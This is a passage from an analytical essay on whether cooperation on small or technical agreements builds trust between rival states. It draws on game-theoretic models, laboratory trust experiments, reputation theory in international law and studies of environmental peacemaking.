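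In a 1980 restatement of GRIT, Osgood put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first. That makes the strategy safer to try, but safer moves tend to reveal less about the government that makes them. Supporters cite Kennedy's diplomacy before the 1963 test ban as a success for GRIT.

Psychologists, most prominently Svenn Lindskold, tested parts of GRIT in laboratory games, often against a simulated opponent. In one experiment, the opponent answered participants' penalties with equal, heavier, lighter or no retaliation, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced heavier or lighter retaliation, but the difference soon faded, perhaps because the opponent never punished anyone who exploited its promises. Not retaliating at all worked about as well as retaliating equally. In another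 experiment, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of cooperation, and GRIT worked no better when the opponent also copied the participant's previous move.

These experiments measured how people respond to an opponent that keeps its word. None of the simulated opponents kept its word early on in order to cheat later, so the results cannot show whether small steps would expose an opponent that did.

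### Why an untrustworthy state may wait

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can become credible only by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information or useful services, so even an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a time. The theory also describes when it benefits the trusted person to "cash in on his reputation".

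A simple calculation shows when an untrustworthy state would wait. Suppose it has an agreement with stakes *s*. Cheating pays *g* times the stakes and ends the relationship, while keeping the agreement pays *c* times the stakes. With probability *q*, there will be another round with stakes *s′*. The discount factor *d* is how much the state values a gain of 1 in the next round compared with a gain of 1 now. Cheating now is worth *gs*. Keeping this agreement and cheating on the next is worth *cs* + *dqgs′*. The state does better by waiting if

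*q* × (*s′*/*s*) > (*g* − *c*)/(*dg*).

The left-hand side is the chance of another round multiplied by the growth in stakes. If *g* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

| Chance of another round | Next stakes compared with present ones | Chance × growth | Untrustworthy state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 1.0 | Wait |
| 1 | Twice as large | 2.0 | Wait |
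| 0.25 | Twice as large | 0.5 | Cheat now |
| 0.1 | Ten times as large | 1.0 | Wait |

With these payoffs, an untrustworthy state waits to cheat if it is certain of another round with stakes at least as large. It also waits if there is a one-in-ten chance of a round with ten times the stakes. It cheats at once if there is a one-in-four chance of another round and the stakes would only double.

The easiest agreements are the least useful for screening. If cheating on a minor agreement yields only 1.1 times the stakes and keeping it yields 1, the bound falls to about 0.10. The state would then hold off cheating for a 2% chance of a round with ten times the stakes. A government that wants to expose a cheat through a small agreement therefore has to choose one where cheating is tempting.

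Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in later work on reputation, early trust-building "typically precedes exploitation, which destroys trust thereafter". In their own model, a spy waits before using stolen information so that the target, thinking the spy knows nothing, acts more openly. Axelrod, in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied a similar choice for a government that has cracked a code or controls a double agent. Using such an advantage risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to save it for something more important.

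### What a good record is worth

If both sides know that a large bargain is coming, a good record on small ones is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy state may wait for the large one to cheat. Suppose one state initially puts the probability that the other is trustworthy at 0.3. An unbroken record of cooperation leaves that estimate at 0.3 if every untrustworthy state would wait. It raises the estimate to 0.35 if a fifth of untrustworthy states would have cheated by now, and to 0.81 if nine-tenths would have.

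It therefore matters when a state built its record. A state that kept minor agreements for twenty years before anyone proposed an arms limit had less reason to fake trustworthiness than one that began keeping them when negotiations were already planned. Governments that present small agreements as the first stage of a plan for larger ones face a difficulty, because an untrustworthy rival then learns what it could gain by waiting to cheat.

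The waiting calculation assumes that the victim will still cooperate when the stakes rise. A careful victim would cooperate only if its trust had reached the threshold for the larger bargain. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models what happens when both sides reason this way. An adviser repeatedly gives information to a decision-maker who may secretly have different aims. If the decision-maker acts on those aims, the adviser never tells her anything useful again.

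When the two parties' aims may differ greatly and the decision-maker's reputation is poor, the best outcome for both has rising stakes. Each increase is just large enough to leave a biased decision-maker indifferent between acting on her bias and continuing to hide it. She sometimes does one and sometimes the other, so her reputation improves a little each time she behaves well. The correct decision in the model is always 0 or 1. If the biased decision-maker prefers a decision 1 higher than the correct one, the equations of Atakan and colleagues imply that the stakes quadruple each round. Over three rounds, they would be about 5%, 19% and 76% of the total. A larger bias makes the stakes start smaller and grow faster.

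The adviser benefits from the decision-maker's good behaviour even if she is biased, so he does not try to expose her quickly. Raising the stakes gradually can therefore produce a long period of good behaviour between parties with opposed aims. But most of the stakes come in the last round, when a biased decision-maker no longer has any reason to pretend.

### When both sides are suspicious

The economist Joel Watson reached more hopeful conclusions about starting small. In his models, two partners choose the stakes together, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. A betrayal benefits the betrayer, harms the other partner and ends the relationship. His *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that in the best equilibria the partners usually start small and raise the stakes over time. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate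 no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

In Watson's model, both parties' motives are in doubt, rather than just one party's as in Sobel's. Mutual suspicion can make waiting dangerous for an untrustworthy state, since its partner may cheat first. In an example with the earlier payoffs, a state that is cheated loses an amount equal to the stakes, and both sides get nothing if they cheat at the same time. An untrustworthy state thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its partner is trustworthy and expects an untrustworthy partner to cheat at once.

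Suppose a side that plans to cheat sees a 0.3 chance that its partner is trustworthy. If it cheats now, it expects 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. If it waits and the next stakes are *r* times as large, it expects 0.3 × (1 + 1.8*r*) − 0.7. Cheating now is better as long as *r* is below about 1.85, so the stakes can nearly double without tempting it to wait. If that chance is only 0.1, the stakes can grow more than fivefold. Deep distrust on both sides can therefore make small steps better at exposing cheats. This works only if each side has something to lose when the other cheats first, and in the easiest agreements it often doesn't.

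Quick exposure of an untrustworthy partner also depends on both partners sticking to their schedule. *Starting Small and Commitment* assumes that they fix in advance how the stakes will rise. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, instead requires a schedule that they never want to renegotiate. Under this requirement, the partners still start small, but an untrustworthy one is no longer exposed quickly. This is probably because two partners who have come through the first step would want to raise the stakes sooner, and an untrustworthy partner who expects this has more reason to wait. Rival governments can always renegotiate, and a new leader may want a major agreement sooner than the schedule allows.

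### Starting small in the laboratory

The clearest experimental success for gradualism comes from a four-player stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by cheating. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, into groups of four. In each period, everyone received 20 points and could contribute either a fixed amount (the stakes) or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice that amount. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their contribution.

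Some groups played for 14 points from the start. Others played for 2 points in each of the first six periods and then jumped to 14. In the gradual groups, the stakes rose by 2 points each period, from 2 to 12, and then reached 14. After the first six periods, all groups played six more at the same high stakes. In two of the 18 sessions, the final stakes were 12 points instead of 14.

| How the stakes changed | Groups in which all four contributed in period 7 | In period 12 |
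|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradual increase | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Six periods of mostly successful cooperation at 2 points did little to prepare groups for a sudden jump to 14. These groups had been succeeding about 70% of the time at low stakes. After the jump, the share of people contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one person holding back was enough to make a group fail. The comparison between gradual and sudden increases rests on 18 groups of each kind, and the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when averaged over all six high-stakes periods.

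Ye and colleagues then shuffled everyone into new groups at high stakes. In the first period, 86% of those from gradual groups contributed, compared with 74% of the others. Good experience in the gradual groups had made people more hopeful about strangers. By the second period the difference had gone, apparently because they had found that their new partners did not always contribute.

The players did not know how high the stakes would go, and nobody could profit by building a reputation and then cheating. The experiment therefore shows that small steps can reassure people who already want to cooperate, but it cannot show whether such steps expose people who want to exploit others.

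Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, used a game in which players gain by cheating. Two people played a prisoner's dilemma in two stages, with 10 tokens divided between them. If the first stage had 4 tokens, each player could either take 4 or give the other 12. In the second stage, with the remaining 6 tokens, each could either take 6 or give the other 18. In five earlier sessions, a computer had split the tokens between the stages at random. In three new sessions, each player proposed a split, and the computer used one of the two proposals.

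Pairs earned most when the first stage held about 35% to 40% of the total stakes, whoever chose the split, so even the most profitable small start put a large share at risk. Pairs did worse with a smaller first stage, which Andreoni and colleagues attribute partly to the kind of imitation that Kydd's model predicts, in which more people who plan to cheat later will cooperate while little is at stake.

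Players learned only slowly to put less in the first stage than in the second. In the 20-round sessions, 36% did so in the opening rounds and 54% by the end. In the last ten rounds, pairs who chose their own split earned about 10% more than pairs whose split the computer chose. A sensible proposal seems to have reassured partners, although people who proposed such splits may have been more cooperative to begin with. For states, this suggests that how a rival proposes to divide a bargain into stages could help show whether it can be trusted, at least until untrustworthy rivals learn to propose the same division.

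Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, separated the effect of raising stakes from that of repetition. In their investment game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. Some senders could only increase the amount they sent each time, some could only reduce it, some could send any amount, and some could send only once. The results were mixed. Repeated play generally produced more cooperation than a single exchange, and people who could choose seemed to prefer building trust gradually. That preference is not evidence that gradual increases work better than other forms of repeated contact.

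### The costs of testing a partner

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) is the most direct test of Sobel's argument. In the experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played as senders or receivers. A sender could offer no trust, low trust, medium trust or high trust, and the receiver then rewarded the trust or cheated. Each pair played for an uncertain number of rounds, four on average. One receiver in eight was a computer programmed always to reward trust, so the human receivers could pretend to be one.

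A selfish receiver in this game who expects the sender to raise the level of trust does best by rewarding low trust and then cheating on medium trust. Kartal and colleagues made each round count half as much to receivers as the one before. A receiver who cheats on low trust gets 42 points at once and 15 in each later round, when the sender no longer trusts them, for a discounted total of 57. Rewarding low trust and then cheating on medium trust yields a total of 65.5. Once the sender offers medium trust, cheating immediately is worth 87, compared with 83.5 for waiting to cheat on high trust.

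In the basic version of the experiment, human receivers rewarded low trust 59% of the time in the first round, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. The 24% figure is approximate because few senders began with high trust, but comparing it with the 59% suggests that more than half of those who rewarded low trust would have cheated on high trust. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had imitated the computer at low trust in the hope of getting a larger offer later.

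Between 54% and 69% of senders started with low trust, depending on the version, and testing their partners this way earned them more than the other strategies they commonly used, but it did not always benefit the pair. Kartal and colleagues compared each game with an all-or-nothing version in which senders could offer only high trust or none. On a scale of joint earnings from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation), pairs in the basic version averaged 0.33 when senders could make gradual offers and 0.46 when they could not. Many partners would have kept a large bargain, so starting with small ones wasted time.

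Gradualism increased joint earnings only in the harshest version of the experiment, where senders gained less from trust and three of the eight receivers were computers that always cheated. Pairs in that version averaged 0.13 with gradual offers and 0.01 without them. Rival states are probably closer to this version than to the basic one, so gradualism is a reasonable choice for them. Even so, pairs using it earned only about an eighth of what full cooperation would have paid.

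Testing may also make partners less trustworthy. Receivers tended to reward high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual game, although the payoffs were the same. Kartal and colleagues suggest that people may infer from frequent testing that cheating is normal and that others do not expect them to be decent. Testing may also have made receivers think harder about what they could gain by cheating.

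### How larger sums change behaviour

The same experiments give some evidence of how people behave when more money is at risk. In the Beijing game, a player who cared only about average winnings should have ignored the size of the stakes. Whether the stakes were 2 points or 14, contributing was worthwhile if there was at least a 50% chance that all three partners would contribute, or about 79% for each. Yet in the first period, more than 90% of people contributed at low stakes and only about 60% did at high stakes. People seem to have expected others to be more cautious when more was at risk, which made caution sensible for them too.

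Kartal and colleagues also ran a version with larger losses for senders. A sender who offered high trust and was cheated got −20 points instead of 0, and one who offered medium trust got 4 instead of 12. Receivers' payoffs did not change. The share of senders who offered no trust in the first round rose from 7% to 20%. In the all-or-nothing game, where the loss from being cheated rose by the same 20 points, the share who offered no trust in the first two rounds rose only from 22% to 25%. Receivers rewarded high trust about as often as before, at 23%, even though cheating now hurt the sender more.

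The students earned small sums, about three dollars each in Beijing and about 33 euros each in Vienna and Konstanz. If a rise from 2 points to 14 was enough to break up half of the cooperating groups, a record of cooperation on minor matters is a poor guide to what governments will do when their security is at stake.

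## Whether a record in one field counts in another

In most of the experiments on starting small, players faced the same game at low stakes and then at high ones. Governments that begin with easy agreements usually change the subject as well as the stakes. They cooperate on shipping rules, river management or technical standards and hope this record will count when they negotiate over weapons. It can count only if the same disposition drives a state's conduct in both fields. A government that shares weather data because its forecasters need foreign data in return has not shown how it would behave under an arms limit.

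Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival would keep a security bargain. Of the states that would keep one, 95% also cooperate on technical matters. How much the government can learn from its rival's technical record then depends on what share of the states that would cheat on security also cooperate on technical matters. The percentages below are illustrative, and the beliefs are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

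| States that would cheat on security but cooperate on technical matters | Belief if the rival cooperates on technical matters | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 85% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

At 95%, both groups behave identically, so the government can't use the technical record to tell them apart. At 85%, cooperation barely raises the government's trust. At 40%, it raises trust to about 0.50, which is enough for some security bargains.

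The gap between 85% and 40% may depend entirely on how often states that are reliable technical partners would also keep a security bargain. Suppose reliable technical partners keep technical agreements 95% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time, and every state that would keep a security bargain is a reliable technical partner. The 85% figure then implies that about 85% of the states that would cheat on security are reliable technical partners, while the 40% figure implies that only about 15% are.

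### Functionalism and neofunctionalism

The political theorist David Mitrany made the best-known case for expecting cooperation to spread, an approach scholars call functionalism. Rosamond (2005) explains in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that functionalists wanted expert-run institutions above the nation state to grow out of practical welfare needs. Mitrany thought the form of each institution should depend on its task.

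The political scientist Ernst Haas turned this idea into neofunctionalism, a theory of how neighbouring states integrate. His 1958 book *The Uniting of Europe* studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. In Haas's theory, firms, unions and officials who deal with such an authority find that their aims also depend on decisions in related fields, so they press for common policies there too. Neofunctionalists called this spillover. Haas expected these groups to gradually shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities" to the common authority.

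Events at first seemed to support Haas. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter describe how cooperation on coal and steel spilled over into other fields shortly before his book appeared, and they place the theory's best years before the mid-1960s. By then, the six countries that had cooperated on coal and steel had also created the European Economic Community.

Spillover works by changing what influential groups want, so it could transfer cooperative behaviour from one field to another without making either government trust the other more. It requires groups that can put pressure on their governments. Haas expected integration mainly among societies with many independent organised interests, a condition many rivals do not meet. Even in Europe, cooperation spread most slowly to security. In 1954, two years after the coal and steel authority began work, the French parliament rejected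 a treaty that would have created a common army for the same six countries.

In a 1975 essay that Rosamond quotes, Haas later conceded that much of the disappointment with the theory came from "not allowing for the possibility that actors' motives change". Interests that had once favoured integration could give way to others that did not. Rosamond thinks readers often misread the essay as declaring the theory dead, when the theory had always allowed for people to revise their aims.

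In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) wrote that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete. They had assumed that integration would end in a recognisable set of institutions, that governments would put ties with regional partners ahead of ties with outsiders, and that they would make decisions in small, loosely connected steps. Haas argued that most governments in the European Communities had stopped behaving this way since 1968. They had begun to link issues to cope with an unsettled industrial environment, and he thought this was unlikely to produce any final set of institutions. His concession weakens the idea that easy cooperation accumulates by itself, since whether one agreement leads to another depends on what governments want at the time.

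### Separate reputations for separate agreements

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that all but the newest states have several reputations, because the same state keeps some agreements much more reliably than others and its partners notice. They reject the view, which many scholars of international law have held, that a state that breaks one treaty damages its reputation in all of them. If that view is right, keeping an easy treaty might improve a state's reputation everywhere.

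Their explanation starts with changes in the burden of keeping an agreement. Suppose the benefit of a fishing treaty to a state normally exceeds the burden of keeping it by 2, and the benefit of an alliance exceeds its burden by 10. If both burdens rise by 5, the state will break the treaty and keep the alliance. If both rise by 12, it will break both agreements. Its allies therefore learn little when it breaks the fishing treaty, but its fishing partners have reason to worry if it abandons the alliance. If the burden of the fishing treaty rises for reasons that do not affect the alliance, such as a collapse in fish stocks, the allies learn nothing when the state breaks the treaty.

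Downs and Jones conclude that breaking an agreement should damage a state's reputation only for other agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

A good record on small matters could count towards a large bargain that the state values more, as long as the same pressures bear on both. If a fishing treaty and an alliance become harder to keep by the same amount, a state that still keeps the treaty would also keep the alliance if it values the alliance more. But the same pressures seldom bear on both technical and security agreements. A military breakthrough can give a state a strong reason to break an arms limit without making it any harder to use an agreed definition or share river data.

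Downs and Jones rely on examples as evidence. NATO officials knew that the United States was behind on its United Nations dues, but they judged it by its payments to NATO. The Atlantic allies fought together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade. Downs and Jones also found almost no cases in the literature where a breach in one area, such as the environment, had ruined a state's reputation in every other area.

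States do punish misconduct in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. This seems to contradict Downs and Jones, who answer that such sanctions are usually meant to coerce. A government worried about a partner's reliability would cut back wherever the next breach would hurt its own interests most, whereas one trying to change the partner's behaviour cuts back wherever that will hurt the partner most. When Washington threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, it did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements.

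Downs and Jones do allow for starting small when a state or its regime is new. Partners have no separate records for each field to consult, so they are likely to test the newcomer on modest agreements before risking more. This stage is short in fields like trade, where a state has frequent chances to keep or break its word, and longer in security, where an alliance may go untested for decades. Long-standing rivals, however, already have records with each other in many fields.

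Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains why states earn little credit for keeping easy agreements, even within one field. In his model, a state with a good reputation will keep an agreement if the sacrifice is no greater than some amount X. A state with a bad reputation will keep it only up to a smaller amount, Y. When the sacrifice is below Y, everyone expects both kinds of state to comply, so compliance changes nobody's mind. For example, Iceland and Lesotho would gain no credit for keeping a promise not to invade each other. When the sacrifice is above X, everyone expects a breach, so a breach doesn't damage a state's reputation. Other states learn something only when the sacrifice is between Y and X.

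Guzman accepts that a state's reputations in different fields may be separate to some degree, but says that complete separation "seems implausible". He also argues that separation doesn't make reputations weak, because if only trade decisions affect a state's reputation on trade, each one counts for more. By the same logic, a state that wanted to be known for keeping arms limits would gain more from one minor arms agreement than from several technical agreements in other fields.

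Guzman's later book argues that a breach has its strongest effects in the field where it occurs and weaker effects in less closely related fields. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replies that the effects need not spread to other fields at all. If a Green party wins power, the new government may be more likely to keep environmental treaties and less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Good conduct in one field would then be evidence of bad conduct in another. Something similar could happen between rivals. A state that is behind in a technology may welcome scientific exchange because it wants to catch up, and for the same reason refuse a limit that would preserve its rival's lead.

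Brewster also asks whose reputation is at stake. When the Bush administration held detainees at Guantánamo Bay in ways that critics said violated the Geneva Conventions, foreign governments could blame the administration, the voters who supported such policies or the wide powers of the American presidency. A new administration could easily repair damage blamed on its predecessor, but damage blamed on the presidency's powers might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint to repair. Similarly, a rival may credit a good record to a particular leader and discount it once that leader leaves office.

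*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports survey experiments that roughly test whether a record in one field counts in another. In the American survey, 1,098 participants read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States promising to treat prisoners of war humanely. Some then read that South Korea had kept the promise, and others that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. Those who read about the torture rated South Korea 23.3 percentage points less likely to comply with a new treaty to protect historical artefacts in wartime.

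Other participants read about the torture but considered a different new treaty. Those asked about another treaty on prisoners were 4.7 points more pessimistic than those asked about artefacts, and those asked about tariffs were 10 points less pessimistic. If Americans would otherwise have rated the artefact and tariff treaties alike, the breach on prisoners still lowered South Korea's rating on tariffs by about 13 points. That fits Guzman's ripples better than complete separation. But no group rated the tariff treaty after reading about good conduct, so part of the 10-point difference may be because people think tariff promises are easier to keep. The reasons participants wrote down had more to do with the issues being separate.

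In a matching survey, 1,000 South Koreans estimated how Americans would react. They expected Americans to be about as sceptical of a tariff treaty as of one on artefacts. People may therefore overestimate how far their own country's conduct in one field affects its reputation in others. If this also holds for good conduct, a government could sincerely believe that its technical cooperation had reassured a rival when it had not. However, the experiments tested only a broken promise between allies, and the earlier table shows that breaking an easy agreement can be much more informative than keeping one.

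### What observers already believe

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) gives a psychological reason why a rival's good conduct may earn it no credit in any field. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. An adversary that stands firm seems to be showing its true nature, while one that gives way seems to have had no choice. Adversaries can therefore earn reputations for being tough but rarely for being accommodating.

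Mercer studied reputations for resolve, meaning the willingness to risk war, rather than for keeping agreements. Applied to agreements, his argument implies that a government will attribute a rival's compliance to convenience and its breaches to bad faith. This is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, under which compliance must raise the government's trust at least slightly if a breach would lower it. Observers who reason this way are making an error that easy agreements cannot correct, because convenience is such a plausible explanation for keeping them.

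Mercer also thought that leaders predict behaviour from the situation at hand or from the history of a particular relationship. Downs and Jones cite his observation that neither American nor Soviet decision-makers seemed to expect conduct in one area to carry over to another. They agree with him that states have several, sometimes contradictory, reputations, but unlike him they think a rational observer should treat these reputations separately.

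Some leaders' trust may depend less on a rival's record than on their own outlook. Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, distinguishes strategic trust, which rests on information about a particular partner's interests, from generalised trust, a belief that others are mostly trustworthy. Russell Hardin's formula "A trusts B to do X" describes strategic trust, and Rathbun uses Eric Uslaner's shorter "A trusts" for generalised trust.

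Rathbun draws on laboratory studies that measured what people expected of others before they played. Under the same incentives, those who expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate, even in prisoner's dilemmas, while those who lacked generalised trust sometimes defected even in stag hunts. He then examines American debates over joining the League of Nations and the United Nations, and argues that trust came before the institutions that were supposed to create it. In his account, the leaders willing to make binding commitments already expected good faith from others. The concessions they had to make to more suspicious colleagues shaped the design of both organisations.

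Generalised trust can exist alongside distrust of one particular state, so it may count for less between open rivals than among the founders of a league. It could still determine whether an easy agreement changes a leader's decision on a security bargain, because a small gain in trust is enough only if the leader starts close to the threshold for accepting. Suppose that threshold is 0.5 and the other state has the weaker technical record from the earlier table, which 95% of trustworthy states and 85% of untrustworthy ones would have. A leader whose trust starts at 0.3 moves to 0.32 and still refuses the bargain, while one who starts at 0.48 moves to 0.51 and accepts it.

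### Environmental agreements between rival states

Researchers have tested whether cooperation spreads to other fields mainly by studying environmental agreements, because rivers and wildlife cross hostile borders and both sides can gain from looking after them. Böhmelt and Bakaki (2026), in *Peace treaties environmental provisions and conflict recurrence*, write that a central claim of this literature is that such cooperation can lead to wider political and social collaboration.

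The most relevant study is *Does Environmental Peacemaking between States Work?* (2018) by Tobias Ide, who summarises it in *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*. Ide studied rivalries, which are long and often militarised conflicts between two states. Rivals have fought more than 90% of the wars between states since 1945. His data covered 1946 to 2010, with 3,164 observations, each of one pair of states in one year. He recorded whether the pair had concluded a water or conservation agreement that set out concrete forms of exchange and cooperation. Most such agreements had four or fewer signatories.

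Rivals were significantly more likely to reconcile in the five years after an environmental agreement. Ide calls the effect moderate and says such cooperation is usually not the most important cause of reconciliation. The number of observations overstates the evidence, because a single thirty-year rivalry counts as thirty observations.

Ide also compared 20 cases to find which combinations of conditions accompanied success, and studied six of the cases in detail. Environmental cooperation helped when the public or leaders paid attention to environmental problems, when both states were politically stable, and when they already had networks and traditions of working together on the environment. It could speed up a reconciliation or make it harder to reverse, but it had no effect if no reconciliation had begun.

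In *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking*, Ide and Detges (2018) counted friendly interactions over water, such as scientific exchanges and economic support, between states that share a river basin. They counted interactions rather than agreements because an agreement may exist only on paper, and governments may cooperate without one. They compared these counts with a five-step scale of relations that runs from severe rivalry to a security community, whose members no longer consider war with each other possible. Their data covered 1956 to 2006.

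The more such interactions two states had had in the previous ten years, the more likely their relations were to move up the scale. The pattern was less robust over five years. It was considerably stronger for states that were not in acute conflict. For states in acute conflict it was still positive but not statistically significant, so a small effect among them remains possible. Major shifts in the international system, such as the end of the Cold War, and the spread of democracy to both states seemed to matter more than interactions over water.

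Case studies suggest how the effect might work. Israel and Jordan used water cooperation to build trust in the 1980s, and when their peace talks stalled in the 1990s, negotiators often turned to water to keep making progress. Syria and Turkey improved relations in the early 2000s and planned a Friendship Dam on the Orontes river. Their work on flood prevention encouraged joint hydroelectric projects. Academics and civil society groups who had worked together on water for years helped the two governments cooperate, but this cooperation collapsed when the Syrian civil war began in 2011.

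Ide (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Cooperation on Peacemaking*, reviewed the wider literature and identified four ways environmental cooperation could help peacemaking. It could improve the environment, build understanding and trust, make the two sides more dependent on each other, or create shared institutions. In Ide's own case studies of relations between states, trust and institutions mattered most. "Trust" here includes mutual understanding, so it is broader than a belief about the other side's preferences.

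Ide also defends cooperation that has no immediate effect. He studied projects that brought Israelis and Palestinians together over water, education and bird migration during the conflict. He thinks these contacts could become useful once leaders choose to reconcile, as the Syrian and Turkish networks did. This is a reason to maintain easy cooperation during a hostile period, although something else would have to lead leaders to reconcile.

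### The selection problem

Governments that want better relations often sign easy agreements first, so rivals who sign them might have reconciled anyway. This is a selection problem, because the pairs of states that choose to sign differ from those that do not.

A simple comparison could be misleading. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pairs of rivals are already drawing closer, and that 60% of those 300 sign an easy agreement, compared with 10% of the other pairs. Suppose also that the agreement itself has no effect on anyone.

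| | Signed | Reconciled after signing | Did not sign | Reconciled without signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already drawing closer | 180 | 72 (40%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |
| Not drawing closer | 70 | 7 (10%) | 630 | 63 (10%) |
| All pairs | 250 | 79 (32%) | 750 | 111 (15%) |

Pairs that signed are about twice as likely to reconcile, although signing had no effect. The gap disappears when a researcher compares signers with non-signers only among pairs that were already drawing closer, or only among pairs that were not. This is difficult in practice because two leaders may privately decide to improve relations long before outsiders can tell.

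In a study of rivals, Ide looks for reconciliation in the years after an agreement, which makes it less likely that reconciliation caused the agreement. But a private decision to improve relations could come before both.

Ide's detailed cases help to establish what was happening before the agreement. Their main result is that environmental cooperation achieves nothing until reconciliation has begun. This fits Ide's view that the agreements speed up or secure reconciliation, but it would also be expected if they were only a result of reconciliation. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to test whether rivals with an agreement did better than rivals without one that were equally far along in reconciliation.

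The water study measures cooperation over the previous ten years, controls for other influences such as democracy, and separates states in acute conflict from the rest. This division partly accounts for how good relations already were, but not for whether they were improving or worsening. Ten years is also long enough for improving relations to produce both the cooperation and the later move up the scale.

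Detges and Ide (2018) ask whether water cooperation improves relations or only indicates that states want better ones, and assume it is "a bit of both". They point out that water is an easy subject to cooperate on, so states that want better relations are likely to start there. They think both explanations justify water diplomacy, since it also brings economic and environmental benefits. Those benefits are a good reason to cooperate over rivers, but a government deciding whether to accept an arms limit needs to know which explanation is right. If an earlier river agreement was only an indicator, it could still be useful evidence that the rival wanted better relations, but it would not have made the rival more willing to keep the limit.

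Reconciliation also does not necessarily mean that trust has transferred. Two states can end a rivalry because one has grown weaker or because both face a new enemy, without either accepting a military risk it would once have refused. Rathbun's argument suggests that a leader's general readiness to trust others could be another common cause. Such a leader may sign a river agreement and later settle a border dispute without the first having led to the second. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure that readiness before the leader signed either agreement.

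## Experiments that follow an easy game with a hard one

Experimenters can largely avoid this selection problem because they decide who cooperates on something easy first. Some people play a coordination game, where nobody gains by cheating, and then a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by cheating. Others play only the dilemma. If the first group cooperates more in the dilemma, the easy game is the most likely reason. The results range from a large rise in cooperation to no rise.

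### The same partner in both games

Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, started with a weak-link game. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. Their earnings depend on the lower number, and whoever picks the higher number is penalized. The game resembles two friends meeting at a restaurant that seats nobody until both have arrived. They do best if both come early, but neither wants to wait alone.

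In the prisoner's dilemma that followed, players again picked numbers from 1 to 7. Each step up cost a player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. The table shows what a player earned in each game when both chose 1 and when both chose 7.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Weak-link game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | $1.30 | $2.10 |
| 1 | 7 | $0.70 | $2.70 |
| 7 | 1 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
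| 1 | 1 | $0.70 | $1.50 |

Twenty-four students at the University of Chicago played five periods of the weak-link game and then five of the dilemma. Each kept the same partner throughout but never learned who it was. Every student chose 7 from the second period of the weak-link game on. In the first period of the dilemma, 17 of the 24 (71%) chose 7 again. Another 20 students played the five-period dilemma twice. Only 15% chose 7 at the start of the first dilemma, and 30% at the start of the second.

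The students also guessed their partner's number, winning 10 cents if they were right. Of the 24 who played the weak-link game first, 20 guessed that their partner would choose 7 in the dilemma, compared with only 7 of the 20 who began with the dilemma. The easy game had therefore changed what students expected of their partners, and their high choices were not just a habit of picking the same number.

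By the logic of Kydd's model, the students had learned little about whether their partners would exploit them. Even a selfish player chooses 7 in the weak-link game once the partner seems likely to do so, because 7 then pays best. But expectations about behaviour can be enough to sustain cooperation in a dilemma that lasts five periods, because a selfish player who expects the partner to cooperate as long as both do has a reason to cooperate until near the end.

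Students no longer had that reason in the fifth and last period of the dilemma, when 9 of the 24 still chose 7 and the other 15 chose 1. Much of the cooperation had depended on having more periods to come, but not all of it, since only 2 of the 20 students in the comparison group chose 7 in the last period of either dilemma.

### When the choices look different

Camerer and Knez then changed only the appearance of the dilemma. They kept three of the seven choices, 1, 4 and 7, and renumbered them 1, 2 and 3, so the choice that had been labelled 7 was now labelled 3. Of the 22 students who played this version after the weak-link game, 11 (50%) picked the most cooperative option in the first period. Among 24 students who played only the renumbered dilemma, 29% did so at the start of their first round of five periods and 42% at the start of their second. The differences were not statistically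 significant. By the fourth period of the second round, 15 of the 24 students who had played only the dilemma were cooperating fully, compared with 10 of the 22 who had played the weak-link game first.

Camerer and Knez conclude that precedents carry over mostly between games that look alike, but their evidence is weaker than this implies. The students who played only the renumbered dilemma were at the California Institute of Technology, while those who played the weak-link game first were at Chicago. The drop from 71% to 50% could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

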